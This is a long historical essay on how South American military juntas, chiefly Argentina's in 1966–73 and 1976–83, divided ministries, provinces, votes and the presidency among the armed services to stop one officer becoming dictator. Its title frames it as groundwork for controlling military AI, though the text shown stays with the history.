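# Military juntas that divided power among the armed services, and what they suggest for control of military AI

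## Military juntas and the danger from one of their own members

A military junta is a committee of officers, usually the heads of the services, that holds supreme power in a state. A service is a branch of the armed forces with its own commander: the army, the navy, the air force and, in Chile's junta, the national police. Most juntas begin with a coup that the commanders carry out together. On 24 March 1976, for example, the heads of Argentina's army, navy and air force met at army headquarters and declared that they now formed a Military Junta, which was taking political power (Junta Militar, *Acta para el Proceso de Reorganización Nacional*, 1976).

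One member of a junta may use the government to make himself dictator over the others. Several South American military governments tried to prevent this by dividing posts, votes, terms of office and troops among the services or among successive generals.

In each service, orders run from the commander-in-chief through the generals or admirals to the units, and officers in that chain largely decide promotions, postings and retirements. An army captain owes his career to other army officers and takes no orders from the navy. A commander who joins a junta therefore brings thousands of armed people who are used to obeying him, unlike a minister in an ordinary cabinet. The services are rarely equal, though. *Los efectos del poder tripartito* (Canelo, 2012) puts the army at more than 60 percent of Argentina's military personnel in the late 1970s.

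Under collegial rule, no officer can make major decisions without the agreement of others who hold power of their own. Under personalist rule, one leader controls appointments, policy and the security forces, and the other officers cannot check him. A strongman is an officer who has escaped his colleagues' control and rules over them. It can be hard to tell from outside which kind of rule a country has. The standard accounts treated General Augusto Pinochet's Chile as the model case of one-man rule until Barros, in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* (2002), read the junta's own minutes and concluded that the regime had been collegial.

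### How a leader escapes his colleagues

Officers who seize a government together need one person to sign decrees, receive ambassadors and settle quarrels between ministries, because three commanders cannot easily do all that as a committee. So they pick a president, often the army commander or a general whom the army respects.

The office gives him powers that his colleagues lack. He appoints ministers and governors, and he usually has a hand in promotions and retirements, so ambitious officers begin to look to him and rely less on their own commander. He controls money and can spend it on the units and people he needs. The intelligence service reports to him, so he learns of plots early, and his colleagues are slow to learn of his own plans. He can get this far without breaking any rules. If his colleagues decide after a few years that he has gone too far, their only remaining option is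 another coup, because when they took power they closed or tamed the independent courts and parliament that they could have appealed to.

In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009), the political scientist Milan Svolik models this problem formally. In his model, a dictator shares power with a ruling coalition. The dictator can exploit his position to gain power at the coalition's expense, and the coalition can try to deter him by threatening a coup. The result may be a contested dictatorship, in which the threat stays real and the dictator has to keep sharing power, or an established dictatorship, in which he has gathered so much power that his allies can no longer credibly threaten him.

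A simple inequality, much cruder than Svolik's model, helps to explain why colleagues tend to act too late. Suppose an officer gains B by stopping an encroachment, loses C if his coup fails, and has a probability p of succeeding. The coup is worth the risk only if

pB > (1 − p)C, that is, if p > C / (B + C).

An officer who resists the president and fails can be imprisoned or killed, so his loss from failure (C) is large. His gain from success (B) is small at first because early encroachments are minor, such as when a friend of the president is given command of a division or an agency is moved into the president's office. If C is nine times B, the officer needs a better than 90 percent chance of success to justify resisting, and he will probably let the matter go. Later encroachments are more serious, so B grows. If C is only twice B, a 67 percent chance would be enough, but by then the president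 may have replaced the officers whose support would have made success that likely. Each officer would also prefer that a colleague take the risk, so adding more people who could resist does not always produce more resistance.

Regular meetings help with part of this. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that when a ruler and his allies meet in a council with respected rules for participation and decisions, they see more of what the others are doing, and their coalition can survive strains that would otherwise break it. In their account, however, a council helps only while the allies could credibly rebel, and rulers abandon such institutions once the balance of power has shifted far enough in the ruler's favor. The rules are therefore liable to stop working at about the time the allies most need them.

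### Whether rulers can bind themselves

Another reason to doubt that rules can bind a dictator is older and more general. Barros traces it to the sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin and the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. On this view, limited dictatorship is close to a contradiction, because a ruler with absolute power can change or break any rule that restricts him, and nobody can punish him. If he announces that he will obey a constitution he made himself, he can release himself from it the next day.

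Barros's answer depends on the number of rulers. If three commanders hold supreme power and must all agree to amend a rule, none of them can lift it alone, even though no authority stands above them. Barros argues that this is how Chile's officers came to be limited by a constitution they had written.

Liberal theory contains a similar argument. The foreword to Barros's book says that only a divided government can be limited, a claim that Jean Hampton and Gregory Kavka defended against Hobbes. The foreword adds that no authority should be able to act without the consent or cooperation of another. Giving lawmaking to one body and administration to another does not meet this requirement, because the lawmakers could still order whatever they liked and everyone else would have to carry it out.

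This answer has two limits. First, a plural body can restrain each of its members without restraining itself as a whole, and people outside it may gain nothing. Barros writes that before the 1980 constitution, no institution restrained the Chilean commanders when they agreed, and the courts failed to protect individuals from the massive repression that followed the coup. Second, a commander whom the president can dismiss at will does not really hold a veto. Barros stresses that Chile's army, navy and air force had been separate, independent organisations long before the coup. His argument therefore also needs something like Boix and Svolik's condition that members have power the leader cannot easily take from them.

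### Argentina's experience, 1966–73

Ten years before the 1976 coup, Argentina's commanders had tried entrusting power to one man, General Juan Carlos Onganía. He had led the winning side in armed clashes between military factions in 1962 and 1963. *Bureaucratic Authoritarianism* (O'Donnell, 1988) says these clashes left the army clearly dominant over the navy and the air force. On 28 June 1966 the three commanders-in-chief overthrew the elected president, Arturo Illia. In *Mensaje de las Fuerzas Armadas anunciando el golpe de Estado* (Pistarini, Varela and Álvarez, 1966), they dissolved Congress and the political parties, dismissed the Supreme Court and named Onganía president.

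Tonno, in *La experiencia política, social y económica de los gobiernos de la Revolución*, reports that the three commanders first planned to govern for about six months, take the harshest and least popular measures themselves, and only then offer Onganía the presidency. They dropped the plan within a day.

The commanders gave Onganía both executive and legislative power, with no time limit on his appointment. According to Canelo, the junta kept only a handful of functions, among them appointing the president, amending the Statute of the Argentine Revolution (the regime's basic law, which the commanders had placed above the constitution) and choosing a successor if the presidency fell vacant. *Pacificar con guerra* (2024) calls Onganía the president with the most personal power in Argentine history. Six months into the job, he told the country that the revolution had objectives and no deadlines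 (*Discurso del presidente de facto general Juan Carlos Onganía*, 1966).

Onganía soon used these powers to change the revolution's stated aims, which the commanders had set out in a document. Tonno found that two weeks after the junta dissolved itself, Onganía's men published their own version, which kept less than a fifth of the original text. They dropped a commitment to introduce a market economy as soon as possible. The original had opened with the restoration of representative democracy, but the new version buried the word "democracy" in a long paragraph that began with spiritual and moral values.

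The officers had stayed out of government partly by choice. They blamed the fighting of the early 1960s on their own meddling in party politics, and adopted the principle that the armed forces would "neither govern nor co-govern". O'Donnell notes that active officers could hold no executive post, which suited Onganía because it made him more independent of them. He also had power over the army's leadership. After a series of conflicts, General Alejandro Lanusse replaced General Julio Alsogaray as army commander. Lanusse at first accepted the arrangement. In a directive to his generals, published in the magazine Panorama, he repeated that the army did not govern and stated that the Revolutionary Junta of the three commanders no longer existed.

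In 1969 popular uprisings broke out in Rosario and Córdoba, and the armed forces had to suppress them on behalf of a government in which they had little say. O'Donnell dates much of the officers' growing dissatisfaction with Onganía to that time. On 8 June 1970 Lanusse led the coup that removed Onganía.

The commanders now tried to keep the next president weak. They announced that they would decide all matters of "significant importance" jointly with him, then took several days to agree on a name, partly because of rivalry between the services. They chose Roberto Levingston, a junior general then posted in Washington who had never commanded a militarily important unit. O'Donnell thinks they picked him for that reason. Levingston would be one of four people making the major decisions and the only one without troops. The navy and air force could worry a little less about army domination, and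 Lanusse would keep control of the army.

This did not make Levingston obedient. When the commanders appointed him, they promised to restore democratic government in the shortest possible time, according to a March 1971 newspaper report, *Junta in Argentina gives some hints*, although O'Donnell doubts that they were in any hurry. De Amézola (1997), in *Lanusse o el arte de lo imposible*, argues that Levingston was supposed to arrange a political way out but drifted towards prolonging the revolution. The junta removed Levingston on 23 March 1971, after another uprising in Córdoba that Lanusse reportedly balked at sending troops to put down. He was the second president to lose office in less than a year (The Press, *Argentine forces oust President*, 1971).

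Lanusse then took the presidency while remaining army commander and a member of the junta. The post was supposed to rotate among the commanders, but he kept it until the regime ended in 1973. Even with the three services back in government, he was able to open negotiations with Juan Perón, the exiled former president whose movement the armed forces had shut out of elections, without telling the other two members. The junta's minutes, published in the Ministerio de Defensa's *Actas de la Dictadura 1971-1973* (2022), record the objections of the navy and air force, and a request from Lanusse that his peers put him on trial for acting without consulting them.

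Canelo writes that Onganía's government had taught Argentina's officers how corrosive it was to have a president above the junta, and the commanders of 1976 put the junta above the president and divided posts among the three services. That reading is plausible, but the design was not the only problem, and better rules would not have ended the commanders' quarrels or prevented the uprisings. O'Donnell describes rival currents in the officer corps that disagreed about unions, big business and elections, and he places each of the three presidents in a different one. De Amézola doubts that this classification still fitted the army of 1971, but he also finds a serious dispute there over whether a political settlement should come before or after further reform.

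The episode also complicates the account of how a leader escapes, because Onganía's formal control of the state did not make him an established dictator in Svolik's sense. He had the legal powers and outlasted a conflict with one army commander, but he had no troops under his own command, and the next army commander deposed him.

### What officers can divide, and what has to survive

Officers who want to prevent a repetition can divide offices, votes, time in office and armed force. Argentina divided offices after 1976 through a tripartite division, the rule that the army, navy and air force share government posts. The shares were equal where the officers followed the rule. The strictest way to divide votes is a unanimity rule, which requires every member's consent for a decision and so gives each member a veto. Rotation divides time in office by passing the top post from one officer to another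 after a fixed period. Counterbalancing divides armed force by keeping forces under separate commands, so that one can resist a coup by another.

Most regimes combined several of these devices. *Bureaucratic Authoritarianism* (Collier 2001) lists the major episodes of authoritarian rule in South America between the 1960s and the 1980s, and three of them are the main cases here.

| Country | Military rule | Device it shows best |
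|---|---|---|
| Argentina | March 1976 to 1983 | Posts shared among three services, with the president below the junta |
| Chile | September 1973 to March 1990 | Consent of every service |
| Brazil | 1964 to 1985 | Fixed terms for successive generals |

Whether a device for dividing power worked depends on what it was supposed to preserve. The rules may survive on paper, so that decrees still carry the required signatures and the president's term still has an end date. The balance of power may survive in practice, so that an officer who tries to override the others fails. Or the regime may survive, with the military still governing, whoever leads it. A division of power has survived only if its rules stayed in force and no officer could override the others.

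Argentina between 1966 and 1973 shows how easily a military regime can last while its arrangements for sharing power fail. The regime survived the removal of two presidents, and the presidency was supposed to rotate after 1971 but did not. A more common mistake is to treat a regime's long survival as evidence that its officers still share power. A strongman can destroy the balance among his colleagues and still keep the military in power for a long time, and several of the scholars whom Barros disputes hold that regimes concentrated in one person last longer than those in which officers share control. A long-lived junta may therefore be one in which the division of power failed early.

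## Equal shares of ministries and provinces in Argentina

Canelo (2016) reports in *La militarización del Estado durante la última dictadura militar argentina* that only one of the seventeen ministers who served under General Onganía was a career officer. By contrast, the commanders who seized power in March 1976 kept six of the eight ministries for the armed forces, two for each service. Canelo writes that they wanted all three services to take a full part in governing and to control one another.

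| Holder | Ministries, 1976 | First ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Interior, Labour | Albano Harguindeguy, Horacio Liendo |
| Navy | Foreign Affairs, Social Welfare | César Guzzetti, Julio Bardi |
| Air force | Defence, Justice | José María Klix, Julio Gómez |
| Civilians | Economy, Education | José Alfredo Martínez de Hoz, Ricardo Bruera |

The commanders also balanced the two ministries held by civilians, giving Economy to a free-market liberal and Education to a nationalist so that both main groups of their civilian supporters had a minister.

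The three-way division extended well below the ministers. Each ministry had a military delegate from each service, so a naval minister worked alongside an army officer and an air force officer. The services held equal shares of the undersecretariats that went to officers. They also took control of equal shares of the trade unions, employers' associations and media, but the army had the most influence on the boards of state companies.

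Most of this comes from Canelo's 2012 study, which follows the cabinet under the four generals who held the presidency: Jorge Rafael Videla (1976–81), Roberto Viola (1981), Leopoldo Galtieri (1981–82) and Reynaldo Bignone (1982–83). Canelo argued against two older readings, one that explained the cabinets by their members' personalities and one that treated the ministers as agents of business. For each ministry she recorded who held it, which service he came from and whether he was still on active duty. Her sources were the regime's founding documents, the official gazette, the daily press and a dictionary of Argentine ministers.

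For the officials below the ministers, Canelo used Marta Castiglione's 1992 survey of 365 posts in the central administration, down to the level of director-general. She takes a high proportion of officers in a ministry as a sign that the armed forces cared about it. If most of those officers were on active duty, she infers that the services wanted to control the ministry closely. This reasoning is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A service might also fill a ministry with its own people because it had people to place, and a list of post-holders does not show who won the arguments.

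### The provinces

In 1976 Argentina had 24 jurisdictions: 22 provinces, a federal capital and the national territory of Tierra del Fuego. Canelo (2011) reports in *Construyendo elites dirigentes* that the army took charge of 22 of the 24 on the day of the coup. Most of the new rulers were colonels who already commanded the local regiment or battalion. The air force got San Luis and the navy got Tierra del Fuego.

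In April and May the government replaced almost all of these men with governors, most of them retired officers, and divided the jurisdictions 12 to the army, 6 to the navy and 6 to the air force. The smaller services received some important jurisdictions. The air force governed Mendoza and the city of Buenos Aires, and the navy governed Santa Fe. The army kept Córdoba and the province of Buenos Aires, by far the most populous. The split had changed little by 1978, when it stood at 11, 6 and 7. The army had given up Catamarca and Chubut and gained Entre Ríos in exchanges with the other services.

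Governors had less power than the division of provinces among the services suggests. The army corps commanders who directed the repression operated in the provinces without answering to the governors, most of whom were retired officers with no troops. The economy minister wanted the provinces to spend less. Between February and April 1977, two naval governors and one from the air force resigned. The first to resign, in Misiones, complained that the national government was giving his province too little support. Canelo suspects that the navy was using the resignations to put pressure on the army. That may be part of it, but the army governor of Córdoba resigned in 1979 in the same quarrel over money, so much of the conflict was between the provinces and the Economy ministry and had little to do with rivalry among the services.

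### The arithmetic of equal shares

Equal shares favoured the smaller services. One way to measure by how much is to divide a service's share of posts by its share of military personnel:

representation ratio = share of posts ÷ share of personnel

The ratios in brackets below are calculated from Canelo's percentages. A ratio of 1 means a service's share of posts equalled its share of personnel. Her personnel figures are averages for 1977–79, from a total of 154,262.

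| | Army | Navy | Air force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel | 62.6% | 25.3% | 12.1% |
| Seats in the junta | 33.3% (0.53) | 33.3% (1.32) | 33.3% (2.75) |
| Jurisdictions, 1976 | 50% (0.80) | 25% (0.99) | 25% (2.06) |
| Senior posts in public administration | 52.5% (0.84) | 28.2% (1.12) | 19.3% (1.59) |
| Ministers drawn from the services, 1976–83 | 47% (0.75) | 31% (1.23) | 22% (1.83) |

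The army was under-represented and the air force over-represented everywhere, but the gap was much smaller outside the junta. Relative to their sizes, the air force had about five times as much representation as the army in the junta, and not quite twice as much in the senior posts.

If the officers had shared a third of those senior posts equally and divided the rest according to the size of each service, the army would have had 52.8 percent, the navy 28.0 and the air force 19.2. The real figures are within half a point of these. The officers need not have used any such formula, and more likely the army had many more people to appoint. But the calculation gives a fair idea of how far the rule of equal shares still applied once there was no fixed number of seats to enforce it.

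The personnel figures are somewhat uncertain. American University's *Argentina, a country study* (1985) puts professional strength at 65,000 for the army, 28,000 for the navy and 17,000 for the air force. This would give the air force 15.5 percent of the total and lower its ratio in the junta from 2.75 to about 2.2. Those numbers date from after the regime fell, and they do not change the order of the services by size.

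The equal division of posts worked because it over-represented the smaller services. If the commanders had distributed posts by size, the army would have had a majority in every body that voted, and the other two services could not have stopped anything. In a committee of nine, for instance, 62.6 percent comes to between five and six seats, and five are enough to win. But equal shares meant that the army, which had most of the troops and the longest experience of government, had to accept a third of the votes in a state it could probably have run alone. Canelo attributes many of the regime's internal tensions to this mismatch.

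### What each ministry was worth

The ratios give every post equal weight, but some posts carried more power than others. The army held the two ministries that mattered most for controlling the country, Interior and Labour. Interior dealt with the governors, the politicians and internal security, and its minister stood in for the president when he was away. Labour dealt with the unions, which the regime regarded as one of its main enemies. In 1976 officers held 83 percent of Labour's senior posts, more than in any other part of the central administration.

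The army also held the presidency throughout, along with most of the secretariats attached to it. The General Secretariat coordinated the ministries and, during Videla's first term, also ran the regime's political agenda (Canelo 2021, *La cuestión política de la última dictadura argentina*). The army almost always controlled the State Intelligence Secretariat as well. These two secretariats were not ministries, so they did not count toward the army's quota.

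The air force did worst in the first distribution, which gave it the ministries of defence and justice. The defence minister had little authority over the armed forces because the junta had kept command of them for itself. Nearly half of the ministry's senior officials were retired officers, the highest proportion in the central administration. The justice ministry was more useful, because the government used it to end the independence of the courts.

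The navy did better with the Ministry of Social Welfare. Admiral Emilio Massera, the navy's commander and a member of the junta, wanted to become president, and the ministry gave him a way to reach poorer voters. Colonel Juan Perón had similarly used the Secretariat of Labour and Welfare in the 1940s to build the following that carried him to the presidency. The three naval officers who ran Social Welfare between 1976 and 1982 had no experience of welfare work, and Canelo describes all of them as close to Massera. In May 1977 the army's general secretary complained in a confidential plan that two ministries, Economy and Social Welfare, had far too many functions and staff.

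So the rule meant to stop any one officer from getting too strong gave an ambitious commander a ministry of his own. His colleagues could not easily take it from him, because the navy was entitled to its two ministries and he chose the men. It is less clear how much he gained from it. Canelo documents his ambitions and his control of the appointments, but she could not measure how much money passed through the ministry because Argentina's budgets in those years did not separate spending by ministry. She also does not show that the people the ministry helped became his supporters.

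Massera did not become president. He left the naval command and the junta in 1978, and about a month later the navy lost Foreign Affairs and received Defence instead. Canelo interprets the exchange as a loss the navy suffered because of his ambition. The navy kept Social Welfare for almost four more years, though, and she still describes the ministry as under Massera's influence in 1981, more than two years after he left the junta.

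### The Planning ministry and the reshuffle of 1978

The three services held equal numbers of cabinet ministries for about half a year. By October 1976 Videla's government had created a ninth ministry, Planning, and given it to General Ramón Díaz Bessone, so the army held three ministries while the navy and air force held two each. The ministry was supposed to coordinate a government that the services had divided among themselves. The appointment also rewarded the army's hardliners for their part in the repression and put them in charge of drafting a long-term political plan for the country.

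In May 1977 Díaz Bessone wrote in a confidential document that dividing ministries and provinces among the three services hurt efficiency and did not give the head of the executive freedom of action. His argument had merit, but he was also a general asking for more power for himself and for an army president.

Díaz Bessone's Planning Ministry was large, with two secretariats, nine undersecretariats and an estimated 600 staff, while the economy minister was promising to shrink the state. According to the newspaper La Nación, his planning law reached the presidency without the economy minister's signature, and the presidency objected that it would make Planning a super-ministry that intruded on all the others. The law went no further, and Díaz Bessone resigned at the end of December 1977. In October 1978 Videla reduced Planning to a secretariat of the presidency, later headed by an air force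 officer.

The opposition that La Nación reported came from a civilian minister and the office of the president, himself an army general, rather than from the navy or the air force defending their shares. Novaro (2026) argues in *Una dictadura sin dictadores* that each service was deeply divided and that its commanders had to keep bargaining for the support of their own officers. A rule that divides posts among services does little about quarrels within one of them. In this case, the army's internal quarrel seems to have done more than the rule to stop an army general from gathering power.

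In the same month Videla changed five of his eight ministers, leaving Interior, Labour and Economy as they were. The navy exchanged Foreign Affairs for Defence, the air force dropped from two ministries to one, and civilians gained Justice, which brought them to three. The air force's remaining ministry was now Foreign Affairs, an important post, but its new minister, Brigadier Carlos Washington Pastor, was Videla's brother-in-law. He may therefore not have been much of a check on the president, even though the post formally belonged to the air force.

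| Cabinet | Ministries | Army | Navy | Air force | Civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videla, March 1976 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Videla, October 1976 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Videla, late 1978 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Viola, 1981 | 13 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Galtieri, December 1981 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Bignone, mid-1982 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

In 1981 Viola restored the services' equal shares by enlarging the cabinet to 13 ministries. He gave two to each service and the other seven to civilians, whose support he badly needed. He brought in men from farming and industry, and appointed politicians from local parties to govern several provinces. Canelo calls the cabinet's growth "ministerial inflation" and notes that the dictatorship expanded its cabinet when it was weak. In its confident early years, it had kept to the traditional eight ministries plus Planning.

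Galtieri cut the number of ministries to ten and left each service with one. Under Bignone, who took office after the navy and the air force had withdrawn from the government in June 1982, civilians held every ministry except Interior. An army general later took Defence as well.

The services therefore lost most of their ministries to civilians, not to the army. Up to 1982, the army never held more than one ministry more than the navy or the air force, which is some evidence that the quota restrained it. But the army also kept the presidency and the Interior ministry in all of these cabinets, so it had less reason to fight over the rest than the table suggests.

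### The legislative advisory commission

The commanders closed Congress and replaced it with a Legislative Advisory Commission of nine senior officers, three from each service. Its presidency rotated every year. Eight subcommittees of mid-ranking officers did the detailed work, and each service had a majority on about a third of them.

The president, the ministers and the high command of any service could propose a law. The commission first decided whether a bill was important. It sent unimportant bills on for immediate approval and studied the others. A subcommittee had 20 to 30 days to recommend approving, changing or rejecting a bill, and the full commission had another 30 to 40 days to reach its own opinion. If the president disagreed, the junta decided.

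The commission needed an absolute majority, five of its nine votes, to pass a bill. Each service had three votes, so none could pass a bill alone or block one that the other two both supported. A dissenting service could, however, record a formal dissent, after which the full commission could send the bill back to the subcommittee, delaying it. The opposing bloc of six would also lose its majority if two of its members broke ranks.

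This was formally an advisory body, and historians long paid it little attention. After the government declassified its archive, Bonvecchi and Simison (2017), in *Una dictadura sin centro*, used the files to trace what happened to every bill that passed through it between April 1976 and December 1983, about 2,100 in total. The archive covers nearly all the regime's legislation except the repressive laws that the junta imposed at the time of the coup. The files are better evidence than the interviews and press reports that earlier work relied on, because the officers compiled them at the time and were not defending their reputations years later.

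Bonvecchi and Simison found that 23 percent of the bills failed. In a comparison group of authoritarian regimes between 1969 and 1999, executives lost an average of 8 percent of the time. The gap is striking, but they define failure broadly, counting bills that the commission returned to the executive or never classified as well as those it rejected. The junta followed the commission's advice on important bills about 82 percent of the time. Bonvecchi and Simison think this was because overruling the commission risked a deadlock in either the junta or the commission.

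A case from their later book, *Lawmaking under Authoritarianism*, shows how a small service could use the arrangement. According to Perez Quiroga's (2026) review of the book, the executive proposed a bill on how the national government and the provinces should share tax revenue. The air force fought it in the commission, and the law the government finally issued did the opposite of what the executive had proposed. The air force had three of the nine votes, so it must have found allies, but it would have had only one seat if seats had been allocated by the size of each service.

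According to Perez Quiroga, the book explains the commission's power by the relationship between the regime's factions. When each faction in a regime is internally united and has its own organisation and careers behind it, each can threaten the others, so all of them need a place to bargain. When one faction dominates, the legislature mostly approves what the leader wants. The book's example is the Cortes, the parliament of General Francisco Franco's Spain, which amended bills fairly often but rarely rejected any.

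Novaro accepts that the rules mattered but doubts this account of the factions. He finds that Argentina's factions were weak, had no lasting leaders and changed sides from one issue to the next. He thinks the officers kept to the rules because they feared that their disputes would otherwise turn into open fighting. The disagreement matters for anyone who wants to copy the division of votes. If the book is right, dividing votes works when strong groups stand behind them. On Novaro's reading, it was mostly the voting rules that restrained the officers, because the groups behind the votes kept breaking up. His criticism fits what happened to the factions after 1981 fairly well. But the services remained separate organisations throughout, and each could appoint its own three members of the commission, so the book's argument is stronger for services than for factions.

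### Supervision of the economy minister

No one in the cabinet had more supervisors than José Alfredo Martínez de Hoz, the civilian who ran the Economy ministry from 1976 to 1981. Three liaison officers in his ministry could veto its decisions. The junta, which included his bitter enemy Massera, also watched him, as did the president's General Secretariat, the legislative commission and the regular assemblies of senior officers.

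Novaro traces this supervision to the 1966 regime, which had put big businessmen in charge of the economy. This time the officers wanted to control the minister and, after Onganía's rule, did not want any single military group to do so on their behalf.

According to its files, the commission sent 463 bills to its budget subcommittee and classed 59 percent of them as important. It rejected 16 percent of the important bills and recommended the other 84 percent, but changed four out of five of these first. It therefore recommended about one important bill in six as the government had written it.

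These checks were supposed to keep private interests out of economic policy, but in part they gave those interests another way in. Companies that lost in the ministry could try the commission. Bonvecchi and Simison mapped the contacts between business and officials recorded in the subcommittee's files, and found that the subcommittee and the commission's presidency were more central than the minister. They add that lobbying the ministry may still have had more effect on the content of the laws. Novaro argues that the officers told themselves they were restraining a businessman who favoured his friends, but did not stop him from doing so. In his view, they instead obstructed the minister's attempt to stabilise and open the economy consistently, which was the regime's own stated goal.

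Martínez de Hoz nevertheless kept his job for five years, in what had historically been one of Argentina's least stable cabinet posts. Canelo attributes this to his alliance with Videla and Harguindeguy, the interior minister, who held off his opponents in the army. Martínez de Hoz's successor under Viola had no such protection. He lost much of his authority when Viola divided economic policy among five ministries, partly to appeal to different interests and partly for fear of a single economy minister's power.

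### Whether the cabinet was "balkanized"

Canelo concludes that sharing out the posts "balkanized" the cabinet, splitting it into territories that different services and groups ran for their own ends. Her figures for how long ministers stayed in office seem at first to count against this. Videla's ministers lasted 30 months on average, compared with 4.5 months under the elected government that the officers overthrew and 17 months under Raúl Alfonsín, the elected president who followed them.

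She calculates average tenure like this:

average tenure = (months in office × number of ministries) ÷ number of ministers

Sixteen men held the eight ministries during Videla's 60 months in government, an average of 30 months each. Including Planning, which existed for two years and had two ministers, lowers the average to 28 months. Without Harguindeguy and Martínez de Hoz, who stayed the full five years, and their ministries, the average is still about 26 months, so the stability was fairly general.

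The same formula makes the later cabinets look less stable than they were, because it caps a minister's tenure at the length of the presidency. Canelo gives averages of 7 months for Viola's ministers and 6 for Galtieri's. Galtieri governed for about six months, so an average of six means that none of his ministers left before he did, and the instability after 1981 was in the presidency rather than the cabinet.

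Still, tenure only measures how often ministers leave. A minister can stay for years and get little done, and Martínez de Hoz, with his vetoed decisions and rewritten bills, comes close to that. A quota may also help ministers stay. A president who dismisses an admiral from a navy ministry has to accept another admiral, so he gains less from the dismissal than a president who can choose any replacement. Canelo does not test this, and the reshuffle of 1978 counts against it, since Videla replaced five ministers at once.

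A better objection to her thesis is that few ministries stayed under one service's control. The army held Interior throughout, the navy held Social Welfare until 1982, and civilians always held Economy and Education. "Balkanized" describes these ministries well, but it fits Labour, Foreign Affairs and Defence rather badly. Labour passed from the army to the air force and then to a civilian, Foreign Affairs passed from the navy to the air force and then to civilians, and Defence had six ministers, who came from all three services and from civilian life.

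The word also suggests disorder, which the newer evidence does not support. Novaro, who once described the regime as largely chaotic in its lawmaking, now accepts Bonvecchi and Simison's finding that the officers mostly kept to their rules for sharing power, even in severe crises. The paralysis came from following the procedure, as in the attempt to reorganise the cabinet. Officers complained in 1977 that the ministries were badly organised, and that May the junta began to discuss a law to replace the one it had inherited from the government it had overthrown. The law did not go into formal study until July 1980, and the government enacted it in 1981, after Videla's five years as president had ended.

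## Argentina's attempt to keep the president below the junta

An equal share of the ministries would have been worth little to the navy and air force under a president who, like Onganía, answered to nobody. The commanders who seized power in March 1976 therefore also put the president under the junta, in a Statute and a set of regulations they signed on the day of the coup.

About four months later, Perez Guilhou reprinted both texts in *El nuevo orden juridico politico instaurado el 24 de marzo de 1976*. He was a professor of constitutional law who considered the coup legitimate and hoped the regime would succeed. He thought the commanders wanted to prevent the rise of a caudillo, a leader with a personal following, and he named Onganía, Lanusse and Chile's Pinochet as the kind of leader they meant. The first objective in the Junta Militar's *Documentos basicos* was to place the national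 interest above any "personalismo".

### The rules of March 1976

The Statute made the junta the "supreme organ" of the nation. Each of the three commanders could sit on it for at most three years. The seats belonged to the services, so if a commander fell ill, the officer who replaced him as head of his service also took his seat. García Holgado notes in *Construyendo instituciones autoritarias*, a thesis comparing the Argentine and Chilean regimes, that neither the president nor the junta had any part in choosing a service's next commander. Any member could call a meeting that the others had to attend, and the junta could not sit unless all three services were present.

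The junta kept the powers that mattered most in a crisis. It commanded the armed forces, chose the Supreme Court judges, instructed the provincial governors, and could declare war or a state of siege. The president received nearly all the other powers, including most of those of the Congress that the commanders had closed, and he appointed the ministers, governors and lower-court judges. But he was no longer "supreme head of the Nation", the 1853 constitution's term for the president, and the office gave him no command over troops.

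The commanders also corrected a legal weakness in the 1966 arrangement. That year's junta had dissolved itself after installing Onganía, and Perez Guilhou points out that lawyers could therefore question its right to reconvene and depose him four years later. The 1976 junta remained in existence and could remove the president for "reasons of State".

The junta made ordinary decisions by simple majority, two votes out of three. The rule for appointing or removing a president is less clear. Canelo and García Holgado both say that it required unanimity, and Buenos Aires Times (2026) also reports that the commanders chose the president unanimously. But the Statute of March 1976 says only that the junta would replace a president by "a procedure to be determined", and Perez Guilhou assumed that a simple majority would be enough for the first appointment. The commanders probably settled on unanimity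 later, by regulation or by habit. By 1982 the navy was treating it as binding.

Argentines called a president who stood apart from the three commanders the "fourth man". According to Canelo, the regime's basic documents required the president to be a retired officer and barred him from sitting in the junta, but the March regulations require only a senior officer. The retirement requirement may date from May 1977, when the junta amended the regulations, although *Las Actas de la Junta Militar* (García, 2021) mentions mainly changes to the secretariat's work. The army quoted the requirement as written law in June 1982.

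The two rules affected each other. How safe a president was depended both on the votes needed to remove him and on whether he had one of those votes himself:

| | Removal by majority | Removal by unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| President outside the junta | Any two commanders can remove him | All three must agree, so one ally in the junta protects him |
| President who is also army commander | The navy and air force can remove him together | Nobody can remove him without his own vote |

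The junta had to be unanimous to dismiss the president, so as long as he was also the army's commander, he could veto his own dismissal. The other two commanders could remove him only if the army first replaced him as its commander.

The Statute also provided that the interior minister would govern if the presidency fell vacant, until the junta appointed a successor. The army always held that ministry, so it would run the executive whenever the commanders could not agree on a president. A deadlock therefore harmed the army less than the other two services.

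### What the minutes show

On 31 October 2013 the head of the air force told the defence minister, Agustín Rossi, that a clean-up of the basement at air force headquarters in Buenos Aires had turned up a large store of papers, including 280 secret minutes of the junta. The government published the minutes uncensored in six volumes. Rossi explains in his prologue to the Ministerio de Defensa's *Actas de la Dictadura* that they are not verbatim records. Each lists the subjects of a meeting, and some have reports attached. They are good evidence of what the commanders dealt with, but they offer little evidence of who argued for what.

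Perez Guilhou had expected the junta to guard the regime's aims while the president governed. Judging by the minutes, it went much further. According to the preface to the first volume, which begins in July 1976, the commanders discussed public-sector pay, appointed university rectors and debated the criteria for choosing an education minister, although the regulations left the choice of ministers to the president. García found that the junta also worked on bills about housing, trade unions and broadcasting. She says it met once a fortnight on average, though 280 sets of minutes up to November 1983 would mean a meeting about every ten days.

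As García Holgado describes it, each item for these meetings went first to the three commanders' secretariats and advisers. A joint team from the three services then tried to reconcile the positions, and the secretaries tried again before the commanders met. As a result, most votes were unanimous, and unanimity became the working rule even where two votes would have been enough. The commanders had a practical reason to prefer it, since the navy and air force could outvote the army but would then need the army to carry out the decision. Each commander also had his own staff to monitor the ministers and the other two commanders.

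García noticed recurring documents, usually headed "complementary criteria", that adjusted how the regime divided power or how the junta organised itself. The minutes often mention reconciling dissent and clarifying who was responsible for what. She interprets this as an exaggerated show of equality covering a balance that was always under strain. That may be right, but the records would look much the same if the equality was real and took a lot of work to maintain.

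### Videla and the dispute over the fourth man

The rule about the fourth man had a patchy history:

| Period | President | Army commander | President outside the junta? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1976 to July 1978 | Videla | Videla | No |
| July 1978 to March 1981 | Videla | Viola, then Galtieri | Yes |
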